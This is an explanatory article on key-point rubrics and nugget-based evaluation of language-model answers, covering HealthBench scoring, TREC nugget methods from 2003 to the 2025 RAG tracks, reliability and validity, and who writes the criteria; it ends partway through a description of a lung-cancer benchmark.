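# Who decides what an answer must cover: key-point rubrics and the measurement of completeness

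## What a key-point rubric is and how it scores completeness

A key-point rubric is a list of points, written for one question, that a grader checks answers against. Researchers use these rubrics to grade free-text answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many questions people ask these systems can be answered correctly in more than one wording, so a computer cannot mark the replies against an answer key as it would a multiple-choice test.

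Each entry in the rubric is a criterion, worded so that a grader can tell whether an answer meets it. The grader, or judge, may be a person but is usually another language model. Coverage is the weighted share of the rubric's points that an answer makes. Evaluators commonly report coverage as a measure of completeness, or how fully an answer contains what the particular question and asker require.

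Rubrics came to AI from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric has one overall rating. An analytic rubric has separate scores for qualities such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric breaks these qualities down into yes-or-no statements. Key-point rubrics are mostly atomic, so the judge decides whether an answer makes a point but does not rate how well.

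### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of black mould on the silicone around a shower. An evaluator writes six criteria for scoring the answer, five that add points and one that subtracts them.

Answer A is four sentences long. It tells the user to open the window, put on gloves, spray diluted bleach on the mould, wait ten minutes and rinse. It adds that if the stain remains, the mould has grown into the silicone and the strip needs replacing. Answer B fills a page. It makes all the same points and adds advice on keeping the shower dry, but it also suggests adding vinegar to the bleach for stubborn spots, which produces chlorine gas.

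| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a cleaner that kills mould, such as diluted bleach | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Tells the user to air the room and wear gloves | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Says how long to leave the cleaner on | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Says to replace the silicone if the stain remains | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Explains how to keep the mould from coming back | +3 | 0 | +3 |
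| Recommends mixing bleach with another cleaner | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total (25 positive points available) | | 22 | 15 |
| Score | | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The usual formula is:

score = points for all criteria met, penalties included ÷ sum of the positive points

The score is s = Σ wⱼzⱼ ÷ Σ max(wⱼ, 0), where wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. An answer meets a negative criterion if it does the undesirable thing. Answer A scores 22/25, or 0.88, and Answer B scores 15/25, or 0.60.

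Penalties make a large difference here, and some benchmarks have none. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes one, ResearcherBench, whose score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all criteria. Answer B would win under that rule, 1.00 to 0.88. With the penalty, Answer B's score of 0.60 is hard to interpret, because Answer B could send someone to hospital, yet a harmless answer that left out ten points' worth of advice would get the same score.

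Penalties reduce only the top of the fraction, so a score can fall below zero. A third answer that said only to mix bleach with vinegar and spray it on would earn 8 points for the bleach, lose 10 and score −0.08. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a paper on training medical models, keeps negative scores for individual answers and limits only the average over all answers to between 0 and 1. Rao and Callison-Burch's software limits each answer's score to that range, so a harmful answer with a negative score gets the same 0 as a useless one. If a model gave Answer A to one question and the −0.08 answer to another, it would average 0.40 by the paper's method and 0.44 by the software's.

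The wording of a penalty also affects the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns points by avoiding the mistake. Reworded that way, the last mould criterion would give 10 points for not recommending a mixture, and the available total would rise to 35. Answer A would then score 0.91 and Answer B 0.71. A blank reply would score 10/35, or 0.29, because it doesn't recommend a mixture, whereas it scores zero under the original wording.

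Several separate decisions stand behind Answer A's 0.88:

- **Writing the list.** The evaluator decided that preventing new mould belongs in a good answer and that the price of the cleaner does not.
- **Weighting.** The evaluator made airing the room and wearing gloves worth twice as much as preventing new mould. With one point for every criterion, and one point off for the penalty, both answers would score 0.80.
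- **Matching.** The judge decided that each point was really there. Had Answer A mentioned the window but not the gloves, a strict judge would have refused all six points and the score would have dropped to 0.64. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives a medical case of the same problem: a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" leaves the judge to settle what is appropriate.
- **Adding up.** Someone chose to sum the points, divide by the positive total and average over questions, usually with equal weight for every question however long its list.

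An error or arbitrary choice at any of these steps changes the final number, and a reader can't tell from the number alone where the change came from.

### HealthBench

The main real example is HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model being tested must answer. For grading the answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, with weights from −10 to +10.

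Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran their own clinical assistant on HealthBench and describe the benchmark's structure in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or global health. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Completeness criteria concern whether the response includes all the essential and relevant information. An accurate answer can still fail them by leaving out a risk or a next step.

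One of their examples shows the formula at work. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint, that treatment has not stopped the bleeding and that blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

- +10 for telling the user to call for emergency help within the first one or two sentences
- −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help
- +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation
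- +8 for giving a specific dose of the clotting factor

The assistant mentioned fluids, gave no dose and did not say to call for help. Its total is therefore −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. The same answer would have scored 17/25, or 0.68, if it had begun with an instruction to call for help. The physicians counted the emergency call twice, once as a reward for including it and once as a penalty for omitting it, so leaving out one sentence lowered the total by 20 points. They may well have intended this, since the call matters more than anything else in an emergency. But someone who reads only the score cannot tell that a single omission lowered it by 0.8.

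HealthBench's axis labels do not always match what the criteria measure. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, the completeness criterion requires an emergency referral to appear "early and clearly", which concerns position as much as content. In a third, a criterion on the accuracy axis includes the phrase "complete response". HealthBench's completeness score therefore omits some of what the benchmark measures about completeness and includes some criteria that concern presentation.

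OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the judge, but others have substituted cheaper models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found GPT-4.1 slow and expensive, so they used GPT-5 mini in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. HealthBench also has two widely used subsets. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that models handled badly. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations to which at least one of 34 shared criteria applies. However, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who judged the same answer on one of these criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

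Similar benchmarks now exist for many kinds of expert work. Chen and colleagues list PRBench, for which 182 legal and financial professionals supplied 19,356 criteria, and LexRubric, which has 12,337 criteria for Chinese legal questions. PaperBench divides the task of reproducing machine-learning papers into 8,316 items that a judge can score one by one. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examine three more benchmarks, all in medicine: HealthBench Professional (525 clinicians' conversations), LiveMedBench (2,756 cases) and MentalHealthBench (1,215 conversations in eleven languages). The share of criteria that are penalties varies a good deal between benchmarks, and in MentalHealthBench it is 39%.

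Developers also use rubrics to train models to produce higher-scoring answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nearly twenty methods that do this for text, images and audio.

### Reliability and validity

People who design examinations want any score to be reliable and valid. Reliability is how far scores stay the same when the rater, the list or the occasion changes. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its makers say it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, says that random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity.

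Rao and Callison-Burch tested three research assistants on ResearcherBench and had two judge models score the same reports against the same 931 criteria. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with one judge and 0.771 with the other, so a claim that its reports were "77% complete" would have depended on the choice of judge. The ranking was more reliable than the scores, since both judges put the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant with only one judge.

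Studies of this kind often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the ResearcherBench test, the two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement, so kappa was only 0.53.

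Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the items they rate. It ranges from 1 for an identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a reversed order. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the common versions. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two judges' scores question by question and found a Spearman's rho between 0.54 and 0.82, depending on the system.

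High figures on both statistics would not show that a rubric is valid, because two judges can agree perfectly on every criterion in a bad list. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick called validity a matter of degree, and wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that new findings can strengthen or undermine it over time.

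Messick also named two ways a test can fall short in measuring its construct, the quality it is meant to measure (here, completeness). Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to rubrics, attributing underrepresentation to missing criteria and irrelevant variance to extraneous requirements and stand-ins for quality.

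The mould rubric has both faults. Mould that keeps returning around a shower may mean that water is leaking behind the tiles, so an answer that told the user to check for a leak might be the most useful of all. It would get no credit for that because the evaluator did not think of it, which is an example of construct underrepresentation. If the third criterion were worded "says to leave the cleaner on for ten minutes", an answer that told the user to follow the time on the label would fail, although it is at least as good. The score would then partly measure resemblance to the answer the evaluator had in mind. Length can have a similar effect, because an answer that lists thirty tips will probably include the five in the rubric, even if its author did not know which ones mattered.

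Dixit and Hosseini looked for such faults in HealthBench Professional by asking five language models to inspect its rubrics. By majority vote, the models judged that 89.1% of conversations lacked a criterion that the user's request implied, and that 55.9% of criteria were too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. These figures are unreliable because the models hardly agreed on which criteria were faulty, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault, and no physicians checked the labels. The same models agreed much more when they graded whether an answer met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

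### Complete for whom, and for what purpose

We can only judge whether the mould rubric leaves something out if we have an idea of what a full answer would contain. That depends on who is asking, and different people could ask the question in exactly the same words. A tenant may need to know that the landlord has to pay for new silicone. A professional cleaner doesn't need to be told about gloves, so for that reader the six-point criterion on gloves and fresh air rewards padding. Someone with guests arriving in an hour only wants to know which product to use and how long to wait.

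Evaluators often have to supply this context themselves. Chen and colleagues report that in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, 39.4% of the criteria concern things users expect but don't state. The rubric's writers had to guess at those expectations, and other writers might have guessed differently.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, records the audience for each case. Health professionals are the audience for 1,496 cases, and patients, relatives and other lay users for 1,004. Unusually, the team also had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria on average. The cases were hard, since the team had already dropped those on which language models scored above half. Even so, either practising physicians leave out two thirds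 of what a complete answer needs, or the lists contain a great deal that a physician would not think worth saying to that person at that moment, and the score alone cannot show which.

Shepard (2016) gives the settled view in educational testing, which is that a test's intended purpose always frames its design and that researchers should evaluate its validity for particular uses. A rubric that works well for checking whether a model knows the standard treatment of a disease may work badly for checking whether a frightened patient got what they needed. An answer can be called complete only once someone has decided who it is for and what that person wants to do with it, and in most rubrics the list of points is the only record of that decision.

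## Nugget evaluation in information retrieval, from 2003 to the present

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search systems, were grading answers against lists of points two decades before HealthBench. They call each point a nugget, a fact that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from a response. Much of this work took place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives many research teams the same questions and its assessors judge what the teams' systems return.

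### The 2003 pilot

Early TREC question-answering tests used questions with short factual answers, which an assessor could mark right or wrong. Questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?" require several facts, and a response may contain only some of them. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a small trial of a way to grade such responses.

NIST's assessors wrote 25 questions and their own one- or two-paragraph definition for each. Six research groups submitted eight sets of responses, labelled A to H. Each response listed text fragments that the system had pulled from documents, most important first. It could be any length, but the groups knew they would lose marks for irrelevant material.

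Two assessors judged each response separately: the author of the question and a colleague. Both began with overall marks out of ten for content and for organisation. Then each of them worked with nuggets:

1. The assessor read all the systems' responses and the author's definition, and listed the nuggets about the person or thing in question.
2. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a definition had to contain them to be good. Later work calls the others "okay" nuggets.
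3. The assessor went through each response and marked the nuggets that appeared in it, counting repeats once.

The assessors therefore built their lists from the responses they were about to grade. If a fact appeared in neither the responses nor the author's definition, nothing would have prompted the assessor to list it, and no system would have lost marks for missing it.

Voorhees illustrates the method with the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", for which the assessor had listed six nuggets. One system returned five fragments. They covered his acting, the riding accident that paralysed him, his work as a spokesman "for the cause" and his part in a remake of *Rear Window*. One fragment contained only the words "the name attraction".

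| Nugget | Label | In the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Vital | Yes |
| Accident | Vital | Yes |
| Treatment or therapy | Vital | No |
| Spinal cord injury activist | Okay | Yes |
| Wrote an autobiography | Okay | No |
| Human embryo research activist | Okay | No |

This method measures coverage as recall, the share of vital nuggets that the response contains, which is 2/3 here. The response got no direct credit for mentioning Reeve's activism because this assessor considered his treatment vital and his activism optional. Another assessor might have decided the opposite.

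### Length as a substitute for precision

Recall alone would have been easy to exploit because, as Voorhees points out, a system that returned the entire document collection would have scored perfectly on every question. Information retrieval usually guards against this by also measuring precision, the share of what a system returns that is correct or relevant. For nuggets, precision would be the number of listed facts in a response divided by the number of all facts in it.

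Nobody could count all the facts. In a trial before the pilot, assessors found the task so hard that Voorhees called it unworkable. The fragment about *Rear Window* mentions a film, a remake, a television network, a leading role and a day of the week, and it could count as one fact or as five. Voorhees used length instead, on the reasoning that a reader would prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content. Each nugget in the response, vital or okay, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

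- allowance = 100 × number of nuggets found
- precision P = 1 if the length is within the allowance, and otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

For a response longer than its allowance, the second formula reduces to the allowance divided by the length. The Reeve response contained three nuggets, so its allowance was 300 characters. It was about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1.

The final score was the F-measure, which combines precision P and recall R:

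F = (β² + 1) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. Voorhees used 5, making recall five times as important, and admitted the number was arbitrary. The Reeve response scores 26 × 1 × 0.667 ÷ (25 + 0.667), or about 0.68. If the system had padded it to 1,500 characters without adding a nugget, precision would have dropped to 0.2 but the score only to 0.61. With β at 1, the same padding would have cut the score from 0.80 to 0.31.

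An okay nugget increased a response's length allowance but earned no credit. Voorhees intended it as a "don't care" condition, so that a system neither gained nor lost by including one. A response that contained all three okay nuggets about Reeve and no vital ones would have scored zero.

The choice of β also decided which system won. Ranked by the question authors' judgments with β at 5, system F came first and the terse system G fourth. When Voorhees tried two lower values, G came first with both, and F, whose responses were nearly six times as long, fell to second and then third. System B, the wordiest, dropped from sixth to last, below a system that returned a single snippet averaging 34 characters. The nuggets and the matching were the same each time, so the rankings changed only because of the assumption about how much a reader minds extra text.

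### How far the two assessors agreed

Each assessor made a separate list, so the pilot tested whether the choice of list changed the result. The table gives the average scores for β = 5.

| System | Average length (characters) | Score from question's author | Score from other assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 0.671 |
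| E | 534 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 0.365 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of D and G, which are almost tied in both columns. The two assessors agreed less on the overall marks out of ten, putting four of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite orders, compared with one for the nugget scores. Voorhees attributed most of the variation in overall marks to different ideas of what "organisation" meant. The nugget scores also broadly matched the overall marks, with F and A at the top and C and H at the bottom. This is some evidence that the nugget scores are valid, although the same people made both sets of judgments.

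The scores were less stable than the ranking. Every system scored higher with the second assessor, and G rose from 0.562 to 0.671. The estimate of how much of a good definition G supplied therefore depended noticeably on the assessor.

Definition questions then moved into the main TREC question answering track. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, 2003 was the first year many teams attempted them. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that with 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. Few of the systems in the 2003 track were that far apart. In the pilot's table, only the gap between B and C is that large in both columns, and the pilot had half as many questions.

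In 2004 NIST therefore used more questions of this kind, 65 in all, and reduced β to 3. Each came at the end of a series on one subject, such as Franz Kafka or the Hale-Bopp comet, and asked for anything interesting that the earlier questions had not covered. NIST also specified that the imagined asker was an adult native speaker of English who reads US newspapers and has come across an unfamiliar name. This partly defined the reader for whom an answer should be complete. But a nugget was still whatever the assessor found interesting, so the assessor had to guess what such a reader would want.

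### AutoNuggetizer

Other researchers began using nuggets to judge summaries, documents and conversational search. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes these uses and a refinement in which several assessors vote on each nugget's importance. Interest grew again with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. A RAG answer, like a good definition, combines facts from several documents. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls nugget-based evaluation the standard for long answers. The paper's system, Crucible, drafts its own list of nuggets to guide the answer, so a high nugget score partly reflects how well that list predicted the evaluator's.

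TREC started a RAG track in 2024. It had 301 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing, and answers could be up to 400 words long. Writing nuggets by hand took an assessor about two and a half hours per question, so the organisers built software to do it. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, explain how the software, AutoNuggetizer, works:

1. NIST's assessors or a separate language-model tool choose the passages that are at least related to the question.
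2. OpenAI's model GPT-4o goes through the passages in batches and maintains a running list of nuggets, each one to twelve words long. The list starts empty. With each batch, the prompt asks the model to update the list, avoid repetition, put the most important nuggets first and keep no more than 30. It also asks for the more interesting information.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget as vital or okay.
4. The software sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay nuggets and occasionally some vital ones.
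5. GPT-4o compares each answer with the list and marks every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported. The wording can differ as long as the meaning is there.

The track's main score is strict vital recall, the number of fully supported vital nuggets divided by the number of vital nuggets on the list. Partially supported nuggets and okay nuggets add nothing to the score. Unlike Voorhees's formula, this one has no length penalty, although answers are limited to 400 words. It has no penalty for errors either, so dangerous advice like that in the mould example would not lower an answer's score. The track checks separately whether the cited documents support an answer.

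Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, object to how the software builds its list. They argue that when the model keeps updating a list of limited size, it may overwrite an important nugget from an earlier batch. The size limit also excludes nuggets, because many questions have more than the list can hold. They instead extract nuggets from one web page at a time, group similar ones, merge each group and keep any nugget that resembles no other. The length of the list can then vary with the question, and they shorten only the longest lists. Each nugget also stays linked to its source pages, so the same list can be used to check an answer's citations.

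Pradeep and colleagues' figures give the objection some support. Across the 301 questions, the automatic lists averaged 18.7 nuggets out of a possible 20, so the limit must have affected many of them. However, assessors who wrote lists by hand under the same limit averaged only 13.7. They called 59% of nuggets vital, compared with 70% for GPT-4o on the same questions. The cap therefore probably removes some material that a person would have left out anyway. A longer list would represent the documents better but could be a worse guide to what the asker needs.

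### How human and automatic grading differ

NIST's assessors graded some of the 2024 answers themselves. They wrote the nuggets from scratch for some questions, and for others they edited a draft of 30 nuggets from AutoNuggetizer, which took about an hour per question. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints the full grading of one answer both ways. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the exchange of goods and enslaved people between Europe, Africa and the Americas.

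The automatic list had nine vital nuggets, and GPT-4o found full support for four of them, a score of 0.44. The assessor's edited list had six vital nuggets, and the assessor found support for only one, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders, a score of 0.17.

Both the lists and the matching contributed to the gap. The exchange of slaves for firearms was labeled vital on the automatic list but only okay on the assessor's. The assessor gave the answer credit for mentioning guns, but this did not affect the main score. One vital nugget, that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts, appeared on both lists in the same words. The answer says that rulers took captives to the coast and sold them there, but doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o accepted this as full support, while the assessor did not.

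In that case the model was more lenient than the person, but over the whole set it was stricter. When both judged the same answers against the assessors' edited nuggets, the assessors marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported and GPT-4o marked 27.2%. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that language models were somewhat stricter, but warned that another model or prompt might behave differently.

Much of this strictness depends on how much credit partial support earns. GPT-4o labeled 18.7% of nuggets as partially supported, while the assessors gave that label to 6.6%. If partial support earned half a point, the assessors would have awarded 38.9% of the available credit and GPT-4o 36.6%, so most of the gap would disappear. GPT-4o was slightly less likely than the assessors to label a nugget as missing altogether.

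The difference also reversed a year later. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 systems that both NIST's assessors and a newer model, GPT-4.1, graded against the same edited nuggets. All 20 scored higher when the model graded them, with an average of about 0.34, compared with about 0.25 from the assessors. Both the questions and the model had changed since the previous year, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Even so, researchers can't correct scores by assuming that model judges are always stricter than people.

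### What the 2025 tracks changed

The 2025 RAG track replaced short search queries with requests of two or three sentences. One covers the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of sports. Several language models proposed nuggets for each request, and GPT-4.1 merged their lists.

The organisers also divided each request into smaller topics, which they call sub-narratives. The sport request has nine, such as "athlete compensation issues" and "inclusion in sports". An answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully supports at least one nugget that belongs to it, which gives a second, coarser measure of completeness. Answers from the best system under human grading contained 39% of the vital nuggets but covered 70% of the sub-narratives. Because one nugget is enough to cover a sub-narrative,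 an answer can deal with most of what the person asked about and still leave out most of the vital nuggets.

A language model wrote these requests by combining related search queries, so there was no real user whose needs could settle which figure was more useful. In RAGTIME, another 2025 track, systems write reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* that each request describes the person who wants the report. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America asks about theories of how the Incas built Machu Picchu. The assessors choose what the report should contain with that person in mind. Eleven of the 50 subjects came with two different backgrounds, so the same question could have two standards of completeness.

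RAGTIME's nuggets are pairs of questions and answers. A report gets credit for a nugget only if the sentence that contains it also has a citation that supports it. A report could therefore contain every required fact and still get a low score on the track's coverage measure because of poor citations.

The nugget lists varied widely in length. In a rehearsal for the track, a language model turned passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 nugget questions per request. In the main test, assessors wrote the questions themselves and averaged 16 per request. Reports in the rehearsal were limited to 2,000 characters, or fewer than 14 per nugget on average, so no report could have come close to full coverage.

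Lawrie and colleagues announced a further task for 2026, in which systems propose the questions a report should answer and earn credit for matching the assessors' nuggets. The task directly tests whether software can predict what an assessor will require.

### Ranking systems and judging single answers

TREC scores are much more consistent for a system's average than for its answer to a single question. In the 2004 track, some teams happened to submit two entries with identical answers to the open-ended questions, and the assessors graded them without correcting for this. In one of these 13 pairs, the two entries received different scores on 12 of the 64 questions. Yet their averages differed by only 0.012, the largest gap among the 13 pairs.

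The 2024 RAG track shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 systems by strict vital recall, once with fully automatic grading and once with human grading, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) ÷ 2 is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order. Random rankings would agree on about half the pairs.

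| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Systems' averages, edited nuggets (36 questions) | 0.887 | 94% |
| Systems' averages, handwritten nuggets (20 questions) | 0.727 | 86% |
| Answers to one question, edited nuggets (average) | 0.490 | 75% |

Part of the drop from 0.887 to 0.727 comes from having fewer questions. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited nuggets, tau was 0.826. The rest may be because assessors who edited a draft started from the software's ideas. Across all their comparisons for single questions, average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54. They concluded that the automatic method was inadequate for diagnosing individual answers in detail.

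Keeping the assessors' edited nuggets and using GPT-4o only for the matching raised average tau for single questions from 0.490 to 0.662. Much of the disagreement about individual answers therefore came from the automatic lists, and a team with some human assessors available would do well to have them work on the nugget lists.

Averages are more stable because many errors cancel out. Suppose using a different list typically moves a system's score on one question by 0.2, sometimes up and sometimes down. If these shifts are independent, the average over 36 questions will typically move by 0.2 ÷ √36, or about 0.03. That is small enough to leave most systems in the same order, but the score for a single answer is still typically off by 0.2. An error that affects every system equally also doesn't change the ranking, although it changes all the scores, as happened when the second assessor in the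 pilot gave every system higher marks.

Errors that consistently favour one kind of system don't cancel out across questions. If nugget lists always leave out safety warnings, systems that give good warnings get no credit for them on any question, and adding more questions won't correct the bias. A high correlation between human and automatic nugget scores can't reveal this bias if both lists omit the same things.

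System rankings are not always stable either. RAGTIME's organisers compared human grading with automatic grading that used the same handwritten nuggets, and the two rankings of systems by nugget coverage had a tau of only 0.549. A related statistic that gives less weight to swaps between closely scored systems was even lower, at 0.417, so near-ties alone can't explain the disagreement. The scores also differed widely, with one baseline system covering 22.7% of the nuggets according to the assessors and 49.8% according to the software.

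Nugget scores averaged over several dozen questions can therefore help a developer choose between two search systems, if the gap in scores is wide and the automatic grading has agreed with human grading on similar questions. The scores are much less useful for judging whether a single answer is complete. The answer about African rulers scored 0.44 on one list and 0.17 on the other, and neither score shows which list was closer to what the user wanted to know.

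## Who writes the list of points

At TREC, an assessor decides what an answer must contain, sometimes by editing a list of points drafted by a model. Other benchmarks take their points from physicians, official guidelines, a reference answer or a language model working alone. The person who asked the question rarely has any part in choosing the points.

### The person asking

People who ask a question know things about their situation that others don't, such as what they have already tried and what they can afford. But they often ask because they don't know what matters. For example, someone who doesn't know that mixing bleach and vinegar produces chlorine gas can't write a criterion that requires an answer to mention it.

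Studies that involve users usually let them influence general criteria rather than the points for a particular question. In *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, a group of patient representatives commented on the four statements for rating answers before the researchers settled on them. Five representatives then rated whether the answers were clear, and a senior breast cancer specialist rated whether they were correct, were harmless and included "all important aspects". Patients therefore had some say over the criteria, but one specialist decided what counted as complete. An answer could leave out something patients badly wanted to know and still be rated complete if the specialist didn't think anything was missing.

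*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, gives communities a larger role. The questions came from a community-driven process, and the researchers based their rubric on guidance from civil-society organisations. The rubric favours clarity, reliability and practical usefulness under local conditions. Both experts and non-experts graded the answers. The team chose not to write reference answers because a single official answer could bring back the institutional biases they wanted to avoid. But criteria this general don't show which facts an answer left out.

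*iRULER* (2026) describes a tool that lets people define their own rubrics for evaluating and revising text. In an experiment where participants wrote rubrics, the researchers graded the results with a rubric of their own, which gave 30% of the marks for criteria that measured essential learning outcomes and didn't overlap. So although participants could choose the criteria, the researchers still decided what made a good list.

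Even if users write the criteria, the judge may not apply them as intended. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members set criteria in one-off workshops, because longer involvement might have been too much of a burden on everyone. Model judges then applied some criteria much less reliably than others. The study concerned images, but judges could have the same trouble with text criteria that depend on local knowledge.

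### One expert

Many rubrics for professional work depend on the training of the people who write them. *Xpertbench* (2026), for example, has 15 to 40 weighted, expert-based checkpoints per task.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) sets out rules for experts who write criteria. The criteria must not overlap and must together cover every aspect of a perfect response. If several answers are acceptable, the criterion must list them, so "names a 2023 Nobel Prize winner in Physics" must include all three names. The list must also ensure that any response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one is good.

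An expert can test whether a list is sufficient by trying to write a poor answer that earns full marks. This won't reveal needless criteria, since a list with ten of them can still be sufficient. The expert also has the same blind spots when testing the list as when writing it. Someone who didn't think of a leak behind the shower tiles when writing the mould rubric probably won't think of it when checking the rubric.

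Clinicians can also learn only so much from their own cases about which treatments work. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that clinicians never see what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

### A panel

A panel can catch points that one member omits. HealthBench used panels for its shared criteria, with physicians first reaching a consensus on which criteria were relevant to a conversation. Kaul and Khurshid note that a majority view usually has a lower error than the average individual's.

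But a criterion that a panel can apply to many conversations has to be fairly general, and such criteria may fail to separate good answers from bad ones. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested this with HealthBench. Judge models tried to pick the better of two answers with no criteria, with five broad criteria, with 37 criteria shared between many questions, or with criteria written for the particular question. They did best with the question-specific criteria. With broader ones, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced a tie. However, the test was easy for specific lists because physicians wrote the good answers, while a model wrote the bad ones by following criteria for unrelated questions. Almost any list that stuck to the subject would have been enough to tell them apart.

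Agreement within a panel also can't prove that the panel is right. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether a HealthBench answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66.2% of cases. Even if all those shared verdicts were correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere between 66.2% and 100%, because the dataset contains only opinions. Similarly, when a panel agrees on a list of points, testing its view of what matters requires evidence from outside the panel.

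### Official guidelines

Clinical guidelines seem to offer such evidence. Committees of specialists review the research, often for years, and publish recommendations with their sources.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, built a lung cancer benchmark in which software writes every list from a guideline:

1. The team starts with a US guideline on non-small cell lung cancer. They collect the papers it cites, the papers those papers cite, and the papers cited in turn by those. They then freeze the collection.
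2. Software converts the guideline into a network of conditions and treatments and an outline based on its headings. It uses both to generate questions.
3. For each question, an AI agent defines the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome concerned. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and weaker evidence. If it finds too little, it widens the search, for instance to a broader group of patients.
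4. The agent drafts an answer from this evidence and extracts criteria, recording a source for each. It labels the positive ones must-have, should-have or nice-to-have, and grades the negative ones by how much harm the error could do.

The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, with about twelve positive and seven negative criteria per question. The number of must-haves per question ranges from 0 to 15.

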